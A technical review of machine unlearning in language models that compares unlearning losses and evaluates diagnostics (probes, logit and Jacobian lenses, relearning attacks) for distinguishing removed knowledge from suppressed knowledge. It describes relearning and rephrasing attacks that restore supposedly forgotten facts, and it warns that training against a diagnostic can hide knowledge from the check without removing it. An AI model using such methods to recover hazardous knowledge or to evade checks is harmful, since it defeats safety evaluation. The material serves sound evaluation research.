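# Whether Unlearning Evaluation Signals Can Guide Unlearning Optimisation

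## Machine unlearning and the ways of checking it

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on some of its data. People want this for different reasons. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask for their personal data to be deleted, publishers object to models that reproduce their text, and developers would rather not release a language model that can help someone build a biological weapon. In each case somebody has to check whether the knowledge is gone. Researchers have built many tests for this, and designed most of them to grade a finished model. Whether developers can also use the scores to guide unlearning is a separate and harder question. They might use a score to pick a model, to decide when to stop training, or as a quantity to minimise.

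### The standard of success

The forget set is the data to remove, and the retain set is the rest of the training data. The retrained reference is a new model trained in the same way on the retain set alone. It is the standard for unlearning because it has never seen the forget set and so holds no trace of it.

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, give the strict version. Let $A$ be the training algorithm, $D$ the full data, $D_F$ the forget set, $D_R$ the retain set and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Training involves chance (the starting weights, the order of the data), so two honest retrainings give different models. Exact unlearning therefore requires equality of distributions,

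$$U(A(D), D_F) \overset{d}{=} A(D_R),$$

and agreement on some finite list of prompts does not establish it.

Retraining satisfies this trivially, but Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call it "often intractable in practice", since each deletion request would mean repeating the whole training run. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, also point out that a web-scale corpus is too big to search for every passage about a given person, so it is unclear what the retraining should leave out. Some requests are to remove a fact or a capability, without specifying any documents.

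Most experiments get around this with small artificial datasets, of which TOFU is the best known. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors with 20 question-answer pairs each, fine-tuned language models on all of them, and set the task of forgetting 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the authors. Because the authors are fictitious, a model could only have learned about them from the fine-tuning, so a retrained reference takes just one more short fine-tuning run. The benchmark is still in regular use, for instance in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026). However, *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) found signs that tests on freshly fine-tuned facts make unlearning look more robust than tests on facts from pretraining.

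### Four objectives

Practical methods skip the retraining and fine-tune the existing model on an unlearning loss, four of which are relevant here. Below, $p_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and $p_0$ is the same probability before unlearning.

Gradient ascent takes the ordinary training loss and flips its sign:

$$L_{GA} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_F}[\log p_\theta(y|x)].$$

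Minimising it pushes down the probability of the forget-set answers.

Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set, with a weight $\lambda$ (Maini and colleagues use 1), to protect what should stay:

$$L_{diff} = L_{GA} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_R}[-\log p_\theta(y|x)].$$

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) also lowers the probability of the forget-set answers, but eases off as that probability falls below its original value:

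$$L_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_F}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(y|x)}{p_0(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how quickly NPO's updates shrink, and as $\beta$ goes to zero NPO becomes gradient ascent. The literature often calls $p_0$, the model before unlearning, the "reference model", but it is different from the retrained reference.

Representation misdirection (RMU) leaves the answers alone and works on the hidden state $h$, the vector of activations that the network computes at some chosen layer. In the form that Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, give,

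$$L_{RMU} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_F}\|h_\theta(x) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_R}\|h_\theta(x)-h_0(x)\|^2,$$

where $u$ is a fixed random direction, $c$ a scale and $h_0$ the hidden state before unlearning. RMU drags the model's internal picture of forget-set text towards noise and holds its picture of retain-set text where it was.

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) sorts unlearning methods into three classes. It puts NPO and similar methods under "divergence-driven optimization". The second class is "representation misalignment", where RMU fits, and the third covers methods that train the model to decline with a reply such as "I don't know".

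None of the four formulas includes the retrained reference. Each loss gives a direction to move in but doesn't specify how far to go, which is a real problem with gradient ascent. Suppose the original model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, and a model that had never seen the fact would give it 0.01. Gradient ascent lowers the probability past 0.01 and keeps going. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so even at one in ten billion, each further tenfold drop in probability lowers the loss by another 2.3.

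Gradient ascent's updates also do not shrink as unlearning proceeds. Zhang and colleagues show this with a simple linear classifier with output $\mathrm{softmax}(\theta x)$. If $p$ is the probability of the true label, the gradient of the loss with respect to that label's weights is $(1-p)x$. Once the classifier has unlearned the example, $p$ is near zero and the gradient is near $x$, about as large as it ever gets, so each step keeps moving the weights by roughly the same amount indefinitely. For logistic regression, under some conditions on the data, they prove that the distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

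On TOFU's 1 per cent task, the gradient-ascent model most resembled the retrained reference at the sixth gradient step, after which the resemblance collapsed. Adding a retain loss did not prevent this collapse. The usual remedy is to stop early, but Zhang and colleagues saw no pattern in when to stop. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) attributes part of the instability to the transformer's feed-forward blocks, where gradient ascent on the cross-entropy loss can make weights and gradients grow uncontrollably.

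NPO has a brake. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by

$$W = \frac{2p_\theta^\beta}{p_\theta^\beta + p_0^\beta},$$

which starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes unlikely. How hard the brake bites depends on $\beta$. Once the answer's probability is a hundredth of its original value, $W$ is about 0.02 for $\beta = 1$ but still 0.77 for $\beta = 0.1$, the setting in Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*. And although the NPO loss cannot fall below zero, it gets there only as the answer's probability goes to zero, which is again lower than a model without the fact would put it. Going past that level is over-suppression. It leaves a mark of its own, because, as Kaleem notes, a model that never learned where somebody was born has no reason to rank the true city below the others.

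### Suppression and removal

Unlearning can remove information from a model or only suppress it. A model whose information has been suppressed stops giving the answer but still has the information in its weights. If the information has been removed, the fact is no easier to teach to the model than to one that never learned it. Suppose a model has learned that an invented author was born in Lisbon. One developer fine-tunes it to reply "I don't know" whenever the author's name comes up, and another retrains it without the data about the author. Neither resulting model gives the birthplace when asked. The developers then briefly fine-tune both models on other facts about the author, none of which hints at the city. If the first model starts answering "Lisbon" and the second only guesses, the first model's information was suppressed, not removed.

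Deeb and Roger ran this kind of test on existing unlearning methods. They fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the supposedly removed facts, then tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first set. For knowledge from pretraining, the fine-tuning recovered 88 per cent of the accuracy the models had before unlearning.

Ren and colleagues sort methods by what their designers intended, classing gradient ascent and NPO as removal and refusal training and RMU as suppression, but they argue that gradient ascent mostly suppresses too. Among the work they review, Schwarzschild and colleagues found that a model unlearned by gradient ascent could fail on a full forget-set question yet correctly answer a fragment of it. When Thaker and colleagues put a forget-set question next to an ordinary one, the model failed on the ordinary one as well. The model seems to detect forget-set text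 and react to it, which a model without the data could not do.

Suppression may be enough for some purposes, such as stopping a company's chatbot from reciting a novel. It may not be enough for someone with a legal claim to deletion. It is not enough for anyone who publishes the weights of a model that contains hazardous knowledge, because others can then fine-tune the model as they please.

### The families of diagnostics

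A diagnostic measures residual knowledge, the information about the forget set that remains in an unlearned model whether or not it appears in the model's outputs. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) was an early attempt to collect such tests, ranging from jailbreak prompts to relearning through fine-tuning.

Output tests look only at what the model produces. The simplest is ROUGE, the word overlap between the model's answer and the true one, and next comes the probability the model gives the true answer. TOFU adds the truth ratio,

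$$R = \frac{\text{average probability of five wrong answers}}{\text{probability of a paraphrase of the right answer}},$$

with every probability adjusted for the answer's length. A low ratio means that the model still favours the truth. To get TOFU's forget quality, the evaluator computes $R$ for every forget-set question, once with the unlearned model and once with the retrained reference, and compares the two distributions with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The p-value of that test is the forget quality. A high value means that the test cannot tell the models apart, and Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. A p-value also depends on sample size, however, and the 1 per cent task has only 40 questions, so a pass there is weaker evidence than a pass on the 400 questions of the 10 per cent task.

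The companion score, model utility, measures how well the model performs on what it was not meant to forget. It is the harmonic mean of nine numbers, obtained by computing ROUGE, probability and a rescaled truth ratio on each of three datasets (the retain set, real authors and general world facts). A harmonic mean drops sharply if any one of the nine is close to zero, so good answers elsewhere cannot make up for gibberish about real authors.

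Output tests take little compute but are easy to fool. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that rephrasing benchmark questions or putting five worked examples before them sometimes raised accuracy after unlearning more than ten-fold. The right target score is not obvious either. Yuan and colleagues tested a TOFU reference model that had never seen the forget-set answers. Its answers still had an average ROUGE of 0.41 against the true ones, because it made up plausible answers in the same style. An unlearned model that scores zero is therefore further from the reference model than one that scores 0.4.

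Membership inference tests whether an example was in the training data. The basic attack uses the model's loss, which tends to be lower on its training text. Variants such as Min-K% use only the least likely tokens in a passage. These attacks can detect leakage in individual examples that average accuracy does not show.

A linear probe is a small classifier that an evaluator trains to read the answer off the model's hidden states. *Eight Methods* already had a heading for such latent knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a set of questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and used probes on models unlearned with CUT, the first version of RMU. The probes were trained on half of the questions and tested on the other half, and at every layer they did only slightly better than chance. The paper took this as evidence that CUT had not merely hidden the knowledge. Kaleem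 later cast doubt on that interpretation by calibrating probes on models whose contents were known.

The logit lens needs no training. It takes the hidden state at a middle layer and applies the model's final step, which turns hidden states into scores for words. The scores show how strongly the correct word is already present at that layer. The method assumes that middle layers and the last layer encode information in the same coordinates. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measure, Don't Optimize* that unlearning can break this assumption while the knowledge remains in the model, and they use a corrected version called the Jacobian lens.

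Activation patching copies hidden states from one run into another. For example, an evaluator can copy a middle-layer state from the unlearned model into the original model and run the original's later layers on it. If the forgotten answer comes out, the copied state contained it. Hong and colleagues, whose patching experiments Ren and colleagues review, concluded that unlearning by fine-tuning mainly changes how strongly stored knowledge affects the output and leaves the knowledge itself in place.

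A relearning attack, as in the Lisbon test above, briefly fine-tunes the model on part of the forgotten material, then questions it on the rest. Some of the improvement is ordinary new learning, so a proper attack includes a control that applies the same fine-tuning to a model that never learned the facts. Of all the families of checks, this one comes closest to the definition of removal, but each measurement requires a training run.

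The families differ in the access they require and in whether they are differentiable, that is, whether one can compute how a small change in each weight would change the score.

| Diagnostic | Access it needs | Differentiable? |
|---|---|---|
| Output tests | Generated text, or token probabilities; forget quality also needs a retrained reference | Probability and truth ratio yes; ROUGE, accuracy and forget quality not usefully |
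| Membership inference | Token probabilities, usually with known non-members for comparison | Yes for loss-based scores, no for the final in-or-out verdict |
| Linear probe | Hidden states and labelled examples | Yes, as long as the probe stays fixed |
| Logit lens | Hidden states and the output weights | Yes |
| Activation patching | Permission to overwrite hidden states, often in a second model | Usually, at the price of extra passes through the network |
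| Relearning attack | Permission to fine-tune | Only by differentiating through the attack's own training steps, or approximating that |

### Three roles for a score

The mildest use of a diagnostic beyond grading is choosing among finished models. A developer unlearns with several methods or settings, scores the results and keeps the best. Papers routinely do this. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports every method at the epoch where its forget quality was highest, and so uses the same score to choose the model and to grade it.

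A developer can also measure a diagnostic during the run and stop when its score reaches a set level, such as that of the retrained reference. The score then controls how far the weights move, while a separate loss sets the direction. Gradient ascent badly needs a stopping rule of this kind.

Finally, a diagnostic can be included in the loss. Training then lowers the score directly, at every step and through every trainable weight. Only this role requires the score, or a substitute for it, to be differentiable.

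Optimisation pressure on a score generally rises as its use moves from choosing between models to deciding when to stop to training. There are exceptions, since picking the best of several hundred models may exploit a score's flaws more than a stopping rule checked ten times. The larger increase comes when the score is used in the loss. Choosing and stopping can only select from what another objective produced, whereas training on the score searches for weights that score well, and a network can score well in many ways without losing the fact. If the loss penalises what the logit lens shows at layer 12, for example, training could delete the birthplace, or it could rotate the hidden state so that the lens no longer detects the birthplace but later layers still can. Either change would lower the penalty. Song and colleagues warn more generally that a model may learn to suppress the measured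 signal while keeping the knowledge. Anyone who uses a diagnostic for selection, stopping or training therefore also needs a separate one reserved for the final check.

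## Testing the diagnostics on models whose contents are known

A score can steer unlearning towards removal only if it distinguishes removal from suppression. This is hard to check on an ordinary unlearned model because nobody knows what the model still contains. If a probe finds no trace of a fact, the fact may be gone or the probe may have missed it. Kaleem therefore built models with known contents and tested the diagnostics on those first. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) had already tested metrics on 30 models trained on the forget-set facts and 30 trained without them. A metric can pass that test and still miss knowledge that a model contains but never expresses, so Kaleem added models with such hidden knowledge.

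### The taught, never-taught and frozen-layer models

Kaleem invented 156 people and gave each a birth city, drawn evenly from 12 cities such as Paris, Cairo and Oslo, so random guessing is right 8.3 per cent of the time. The forget set has 48 people, the retain set has 60, and the other 48 are controls whom no model learns about. Each city is a single token, so the output tests, the probes and the logit lens all concern the same one-word answer. Kaleem ran everything on two small networks, GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters, 12 layers) and Qwen3-0.6B-Base (596 million parameters, 28 layers).

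The taught model learned about the people in the forget and retain sets until it could answer almost every question about them. The never-taught model started from the same base network and trained for the same number of epochs, but without the forget-set people. It is the experiment's retrained reference and names the forget-set people's cities correctly 2 to 6 per cent of the time. Kaleem trained three copies with different random seeds.

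The frozen-layer models still contain the facts but do not output them. Kaleem unlearned the taught model with NPO and a retain term, updating only the last layer or the last three in GPT-2, and the last layer or the last seven in Qwen3. On any input, the hidden states leaving the frozen layers are bit-for-bit identical to the taught model's, so they keep whatever it had computed about a person by that depth. The logit lens showed that the city is already readable in the frozen layers, which freezing alone does not guarantee.

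### Comparing models fairly

Harsher unlearning removes more knowledge but also does more damage to the model, so comparing a gently unlearned model with a harshly unlearned one would partly measure the damage. Kaleem checked each run every 20 or 40 steps and kept the earliest checkpoint that met three conditions. Forget-set accuracy had to be at most 15 per cent and retain-set accuracy at least 80 per cent of the taught model's. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary sentences, had to be at most 1.2 times the taught model's.

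The frozen-layer models met these conditions easily, but the real methods often failed to. On GPT-2, two of three NPO runs qualified and RMU never did. On Qwen3, RMU qualified only after Kaleem ran it for 1,500 steps instead of 600, and then only just, with a forget-set accuracy of 0.149 and a perplexity ratio of 1.195. NPO on Qwen3 needed a looser perplexity limit of 1.35, which Kaleem set after the first runs had failed. Gradient difference never qualified on either network.

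Every diagnostic gives one score per forget-set person. To compare a model with the never-taught one, Kaleem used the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which has a simple interpretation. Pick one person's score at random from each model, $s_M$ from the model under test and $s_0$ from the never-taught model. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_M > s_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_M = s_0).$$

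A value of 0.5 means the diagnostic does not distinguish the two models. Near 1, the tested model almost always scores higher, and near 0, it almost always scores lower. The spare never-taught models show how much this value varies by chance. On GPT-2, their values stayed between 0.44 and 0.56. On Qwen3, the range was similar for most diagnostics but wider for the log-probability of the answer and for the lens's measure of how far the answer falls between the middle layers and the output (0.37 to 0.63).

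AUROC measures how reliably two sets of scores differ, but not by how much. For that, Kaleem also placed each model on a normalised scale,

$$\text{position}(M) = \frac{\bar d(M) - \bar d(\text{never taught})}{\bar d(\text{taught}) - \bar d(\text{never taught})},$$

where $\bar d$ is the mean score. The never-taught model sits at 0 and the taught model at 1. Positions can exceed 1. Suppose that brief fine-tuning raises accuracy by 2 points in the never-taught model, 4 in the taught model and 8 in an unlearned one. The unlearned model's position is then (8 − 2)/(4 − 2) = 3. The example also shows a weakness of the scale, since small measurement errors turn into large changes in position whenever the two endpoints lie close together.

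### Output tests fail and internal tests pass

Questioning did not expose the frozen-layer models. Their AUROC against the never-taught model was 0.52 to 0.55 on the training questions and 0.51 to 0.58 on paraphrases. An auditor who saw only the answers would conclude that these models had forgotten.

The internal diagnostics did separate them. Kaleem's linear probe predicts the city from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, and each person was scored only by probes trained without prompts about that person. At the last layer, the probe gave AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.89. The logit lens, summarised by its peak over the middle layers, gave 0.88 to 1.00. Kaleem's relearning attack fine-tuned on half of the forget-set people and tested on the other half, with a control run on people no model had learned about. The relearning gain gave AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.80.

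Part of this success was guaranteed. The hidden states at a frozen layer are identical to the taught model's, so a probe or lens that finds the facts there in the taught model will also find them after retraining. The last-layer probe is the harder test because it reads the states after the retrained layers have acted on them, and it still found the cities.

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) observed a similar gap emerge between outputs and hidden states during training. They trained small transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text from a version of the grammar with some of its rules deleted. The share of deleted rules in the models' output fell quickly from about half to near zero. The hidden states continued to represent a deleted rule as equivalent to the surviving ones, and this equivalence broke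 down only after orders of magnitude more steps. The fine-tuning used no unlearning loss, so the timings may not carry over to unlearning. Still, a developer who had stopped this training when the outputs changed would have stopped long before the hidden states changed.

### Probes and relearning disagree about NPO and RMU

The internal diagnostics gave conflicting results on real unlearning methods, although they had passed the same calibration. The table gives Kaleem's results for Qwen3, each compared with the never-taught model.

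| Diagnostic | Frozen-layer models | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last layer, AUROC | 0.83–0.88 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Probe at layer 21, position | 0.78–1.00 | 0.01–0.11 | 0.00 |
| Logit-lens peak, AUROC | 0.88–0.99 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Relearning gain, AUROC | 0.65–0.80 (both networks) | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |
| Relearning gain, position | 1.3–3.2 | 0.70–0.84 | 3.2 |

Both methods appeared to have removed the facts when tested with the probe. Its accuracy on the forget-set people was 11 to 17 per cent for NPO and 10 per cent for RMU, against 10 per cent for the never-taught model. But the relearning test suggested that the facts were still there, and the RMU model recovered them faster than the taught model did.

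The evidence is much stronger for RMU than for NPO. For NPO, the AUROCs of the last-layer probe and of relearning cover nearly the same range, so the disagreement appears only on the normalised scale, which Kaleem acknowledges is unstable for relearning. Kaleem also ran relearning on only one never-taught model, so the variation between such models is unknown. The two GPT-2 NPO models add some support, scoring 0.52 to 0.61 on the probes and 0.69 and 0.61 on relearning.

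The placement of the probes may explain the RMU result. Kaleem let RMU change only the feed-forward parts of layers 18 to 20, while the probes read layer 21 and the last layer, both above the edit. The layers below 18 are unchanged from the taught model, much as in the frozen-layer models. The partial trace found with the logit lens in the middle layers fits this explanation. If it is right, a probe placed above an edit can miss knowledge that remains below it, and the RMU result is not evidence of knowledge that no probe could find.

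NPO needs a different explanation, since it changed every layer. Kaleem suggests that the weights may remain close to those of the taught model even when the hidden states no longer carry a linear signal. An experiment by Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, supports the idea that the starting weights matter. They trained a model that knew English and Korean to copy the output probabilities of a model that had seen only English, until the two agreed almost perfectly. When they then fine-tuned both on Korean, the copy learned it much faster than the English-only model. A second copy, which differed only in starting from random weights, learned Korean at about the same speed as the English-only model.

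*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) found that in image classifiers, the distance between the unlearned and original weights predicted resistance to relearning. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that the size of the change matters less than whether it falls on the weights that the forgotten material depends on. In *Lost but not erased* (2026), a speech model that had learned German and then switched to French relearned German faster than models that had never learned it. This advantage shrank most when the experimenters replaced the earliest layers.

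Fast relearning could also come from general practice with questions of this form rather than from remaining knowledge. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) tested for this by matching the amount of exposure. In every seed, associations that a model had once learned still came back faster than it learned new ones. Kaleem's comparison may even understate how much knowledge remained, because the control run, on sentences about other people's birthplaces, may also have revived some of the forgotten cities. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that fine-tuning on text with the same sentence structure as the forgotten text could restore the forgotten answers almost completely within about 24 steps.

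### What "probe accuracy at chance" establishes

A developer might want to stop unlearning once a probe does no better than guessing. On Qwen3, that rule would have accepted the RMU model, even though it relearned the facts faster than the taught model did. Neither NPO nor RMU had trained against a probe, so the rule failed even without optimisation pressure on the score.

A positive probe result is therefore stronger evidence than a negative one. If a probe recovers the city well above the never-taught model's level, the model contains the information, and the developer has reason to reject the model. A negative result shows only that this kind of probe found nothing at this layer. The near-chance probe results in *The WMDP Benchmark* were negative results of this kind.

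Chance is also generally the wrong target, because a model can have features that separate a category it has never seen. The never-taught model in Kaleem's testbed just happens to score close to chance. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) probed image classifiers after unlearning one of ten classes. For two methods whose probe scores came closer to the retrained model's, a probe still recovered the forgotten class 49.4 and 54.2 per cent of the time.

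Scores below chance are no better as a goal. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) fitted a two-way probe to tell memorised passages from paraphrases. After they trained a model to align the two groups, a new probe at the deepest layer got every held-out passage wrong. Reversing that probe's answers would make every one right, so the two groups could still be told apart despite the accuracy of zero. They recommend reporting the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy, and comparing it with the result for shuffled labels.

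Their results for existing methods also differ from Kaleem's. On Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model, the corrected probe accuracy was 0.929 both before unlearning and after NPO, and 0.857 after RMU. One reason may be that their probe detects whether a model has memorised a passage, while Kaleem's must identify a particular city. The Pythia-70M accuracies are also weak evidence by themselves, because at least 5% of random label shufflings reach 0.929 when the best result from five depths is used. The pattern was clearer on a small transformer that had learned one injected sentence, where none of five unlearning methods moved the probe's accuracy from 1.000. Whether NPO lowers a probe's accuracy thus seems to depend on what the probe detects.

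### Over-suppression in the answer probabilities

In Kaleem's study, the only signal that flagged every unlearned model was the output probability of the true city, which was too small to affect any answer. On GPT-2, the never-taught model gave the true city a mean log-probability of −9.0 nats, or about one in 8,000 (a nat is a factor of about 2.7). An even guess among 12 cities would be −2.5, but fine-tuning presumably taught the model to name some city confidently for every person, which leaves little probability for the rest. The frozen-layer models averaged −46 and −28, and the two NPO models averaged −33 and −36.

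On Qwen3, the never-taught model averaged −11.4 and the frozen-layer models averaged about −70. NPO put the answer 23 to 46 nats below the never-taught level, and RMU put it 8 nats below. The AUROC was between 0.10 and 0.17 for every unlearned model on both networks.

Some of this drop is general damage. NPO lowered the log-probability of answers about the control people, whom no model had learned about, by 10 to 17 nats. Forget-set answers fell by 8 to 10 nats more than the controls on GPT-2, and by 13 to 32 more on Qwen3. RMU did almost no measurable damage to the controls, and about 7 nats of its 8-nat drop were specific to the forget set. The larger gap for NPO agrees with *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025), which trained classifiers to recognise unlearned models from their responses and found NPO's traces easier to detect than RMU's.

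Kaleem cites Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, as an independent finding of over-suppression, pointing to a gap of 2.82 nats below the never-learned level. Kaleem misreads this figure, which refers to the loss. A lower loss means that the answer was more likely than in a model that had never learned it, so the gap is a sign of residual knowledge, the opposite of over-suppression. Yang and Yeung do report over-suppression elsewhere. Gradient ascent and NPO raised the loss on forgotten facts far above the retrained reference's, even after a search over 32 configurations.

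Over-suppression is limited as a guide to removal because it shows that training lowered an answer's probability, but not whether the model still holds the fact. On Qwen3, the frozen-layer models had the lowest probabilities of all, although they certainly keep the facts. The signal does give unlearning a level to aim for, which is the never-taught model's probability.

Reaching the retrained reference's level proves little, however. Yang and Yeung took models that knew the facts and subtracted 10 from the token scores of the answers meant to be forgotten, which left the knowledge intact. In 12 of 45 test cases, the answer happened to land close enough to the reference's level for the model to pass all their output-based tests. Kaleem calls the log-probability test the least demanding in the study. It does need the least access, but it also needs a matched model that was never taught the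 facts, and unlearning exists largely to avoid training one.

### A drift test that rejects a known removal

Some studies measure how far a model's hidden states move during unlearning. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), for instance, reports these distances alongside accuracy. An earlier, unpublished version of Kaleem's study counted a change as specific to the forget set if the hidden states for forget-set people moved at least 1.5 times as far from the taught model's as those for the control people.

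Kaleem then tested the rule on LEACE, an edit known to remove from the hidden states all the information a linear classifier could use to tell the cities apart. Probe accuracy after LEACE was zero at every layer. On GPT-2 the drift ratio was 1.08 to 1.40, so the rule rejected the edit at every layer, and on Qwen3 it accepted the edit only from layer 21 upwards. Even the never-taught GPT-2 model failed the rule, with a drift ratio of 1.02 to 1.26.

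The rule also made the opposite mistake on Qwen3, where it accepted a frozen-layer model at its last layer, with a ratio of 1.60, although the 27 layers below had not changed. It gave RMU its highest ratios, 2.9 to 3.4, and rejected every NPO model. How far a hidden state moves does not determine whether it still encodes the city, since a small move along the right direction can remove the city and a large move can leave it intact. LEACE is known to remove only linear information, so a more flexible classifier might still find something, but the rule's rejection of the never-taught model is enough to rule out the 1.5 threshold.

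### How far the calibration carries

Both networks are tiny by current standards, and each comparison uses only 48 people, with one invented, one-word fact each. A fact that appears in thousands of a large model's training documents may be stored in many more places. Deeb and Roger found that unlearning looks more robust when the facts are freshly fine-tuned, which suggests that facts from pretraining would, if anything, be harder to remove.

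The measurements can also go wrong in ways that are hard to notice. In an earlier version of the analysis, Kaleem's code padded GPT-2's prompts without correcting the position numbers, so the taught model's accuracy on the forget set came out as 0.38 instead of 1.0. Kaleem had to select every checkpoint again after fixing the error, because the matched conditions depend on accuracy. If a score with a mistake like this were used to guide training, the mistake would also change the model.

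The most serious limit is that the frozen-layer models hide knowledge in only one way, beneath retrained top layers. Yang and Yeung also built a router, which sends any prompt that names a forgotten subject to the original base model and every other prompt to the model that knows the facts. Their output-based screen detected the router in 35 of 45 cases, through small inconsistencies between the two models' probabilities. A probe like the one that passed Kaleem's calibration would probably do worse, because on a prompt about a forgotten person it would read the base model's hidden states and find nothing, even though the model that knows the answer is still intact.

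## Whether a diagnostic predicts what can be recovered later

Kaleem's testbed shows which diagnostics can find knowledge that is certainly present. A developer about to release an unlearned model has a more practical concern about how much of the forgotten material would return if someone fine-tuned it. Song and colleagues tested whether a score taken beforehand could predict this, using publicly released models and their own diagnostic, J-Access.

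### How J-Access works

J-Access measures how often a forgotten subject is still available in a model's middle layers when the model does not name it. Each test question refers to an invented TOFU author without giving the name, and the target tokens are the author's full name and its pieces. A second version, which Song and colleagues call the knowledge level, adds the main words of the answer to the targets.

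The next step turns hidden states into words. Since unlearning can shift a layer's coordinates and so mislead the logit lens, Song and colleagues use the Jacobian lens, from the 2026 interpretability paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It first carries the middle-layer state forward to the last layer. If one entry of a hidden state at layer $\ell$ changes slightly, every entry of the last layer's state shifts a little too, and the Jacobian is the matrix of all those shifts. The lens uses its average,

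$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

over ordinary prompts (1,000 in the original paper), over positions $t$ in the text, and over positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards. This gives one fixed matrix per layer, and the scores for all words in the vocabulary are

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell),$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn last-layer states into word scores. With the identity matrix in place of $J_\ell$, this is the logit lens again. The averaging matters because the Jacobian of a single prompt would mix the model's general readiness to say a word with whatever that prompt happens to do with it.

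The lens is still a linear approximation to nonlinear layers. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of a network, so Song and colleagues read a band of middle-to-late layers, which they chose using held-out authors. The lens also handles only single tokens, so they accept a piece of a name as a match.

A question counts as a hit if any target token is among the ten highest-scoring tokens at any of the audited layers and positions. J-Access leaves out the questions on which the model itself produces a target token, since ordinary output tests already catch those. The access rate $A$ is the share of hits among the remaining questions. Even a model that never saw the authors gets some hits, so the final score places the unlearned model $M$ between two others:

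$$\text{J-Access}(M) = \frac{A(M) - A(\text{retrained})}{A(\text{original}) - A(\text{retrained})}.$$

Suppose there are 200 questions and the unlearned model names the author on 40 of them. J-Access ignores those 40. On the other 160, the lens finds a target token 72 times in the unlearned model (0.45), 104 times in the original (0.65) and 24 times in the retrained reference (0.15). The score is (0.45 − 0.15)/(0.65 − 0.15) = 0.6, so unlearning has closed 40 per cent of the gap between the original and the reference. Each unlearned model has its own set of unanswered questions, so the scores of two models are based on somewhat different questions.

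### The audit of 398 public models

Song and colleagues scored all 398 unlearned TOFU models released by the OpenUnlearning project. Of these, 85 per cent had a higher access rate than the retrained reference, and 73 per cent had a significantly higher one after correction for multiple testing. The median score was 0.69, so the typical model had closed less than a third of the gap.

| Method | What it trains the model to do | Above the reference | Median J-Access |
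|---|---|---|---|
| IdkNLL | Reply "I don't know" | 100% | 1.00 |
| RMU | Turn hidden states for forget-set text into noise | 83% | 0.88 |
| UNDIAL | Copy its old outputs with the true token's score lowered | 100% | 0.88 |
| AltPO | Prefer an invented answer to the true one | 85% | 0.75 |
| Gradient difference | Lower the true answer's probability while training on the retain set | 85% | 0.62 |
| SimNPO | As NPO, but without comparison to the original model | 98% | 0.62 |
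| IdkDPO | Prefer "I don't know" to the true answer | 87% | 0.59 |
| NPO | Lower the true answer's probability, with a brake | 46% | 0.00 |

The pool is a grid of settings, some of them weak, so the median describes the grid rather than the models a careful developer would release. But many models that passed the usual output and utility tests were also above the reference. The signal also seems to be real, because it disappeared for comparable authors whom the models had never seen and remained when Song and colleagues refitted the lens on the unlearned models.

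NPO differs from the other methods in having a median of zero, which could mean that it removes more than they do. It could also reflect over-suppression inside the network, since Kaleem's logit-lens readings for NPO on Qwen3 were lower than those of a model that had never learned the facts. J-Access alone cannot distinguish these two explanations.

### Whole models are predictable, single facts are not

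For the predictive test, Song and colleagues sampled models covering all eight methods and a range of forget-quality scores. They attacked each model by fine-tuning it on questions about some of the forgotten authors, then questioned it about others. An answer counted as revived if its word overlap with the truth was below half of the original model's before the attack and at least half afterwards. They put the retrained reference through the same attack and subtracted its revival rate from each model's. They also recorded how many steps each model needed before its average probability for the true answers reached half of the original model's.

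Spearman correlations compare rankings and run from −1 to 1. Higher J-Access before the attack correlated with more revival (+0.35) and fewer steps to recover (−0.70). The correlation with revival hardly changed after controlling for forget quality and model utility (+0.33), so the score contains information that the output tests lack. Among models unlearned by the same method, the correlation was +0.45, or +0.71 with the knowledge-level version of the score.

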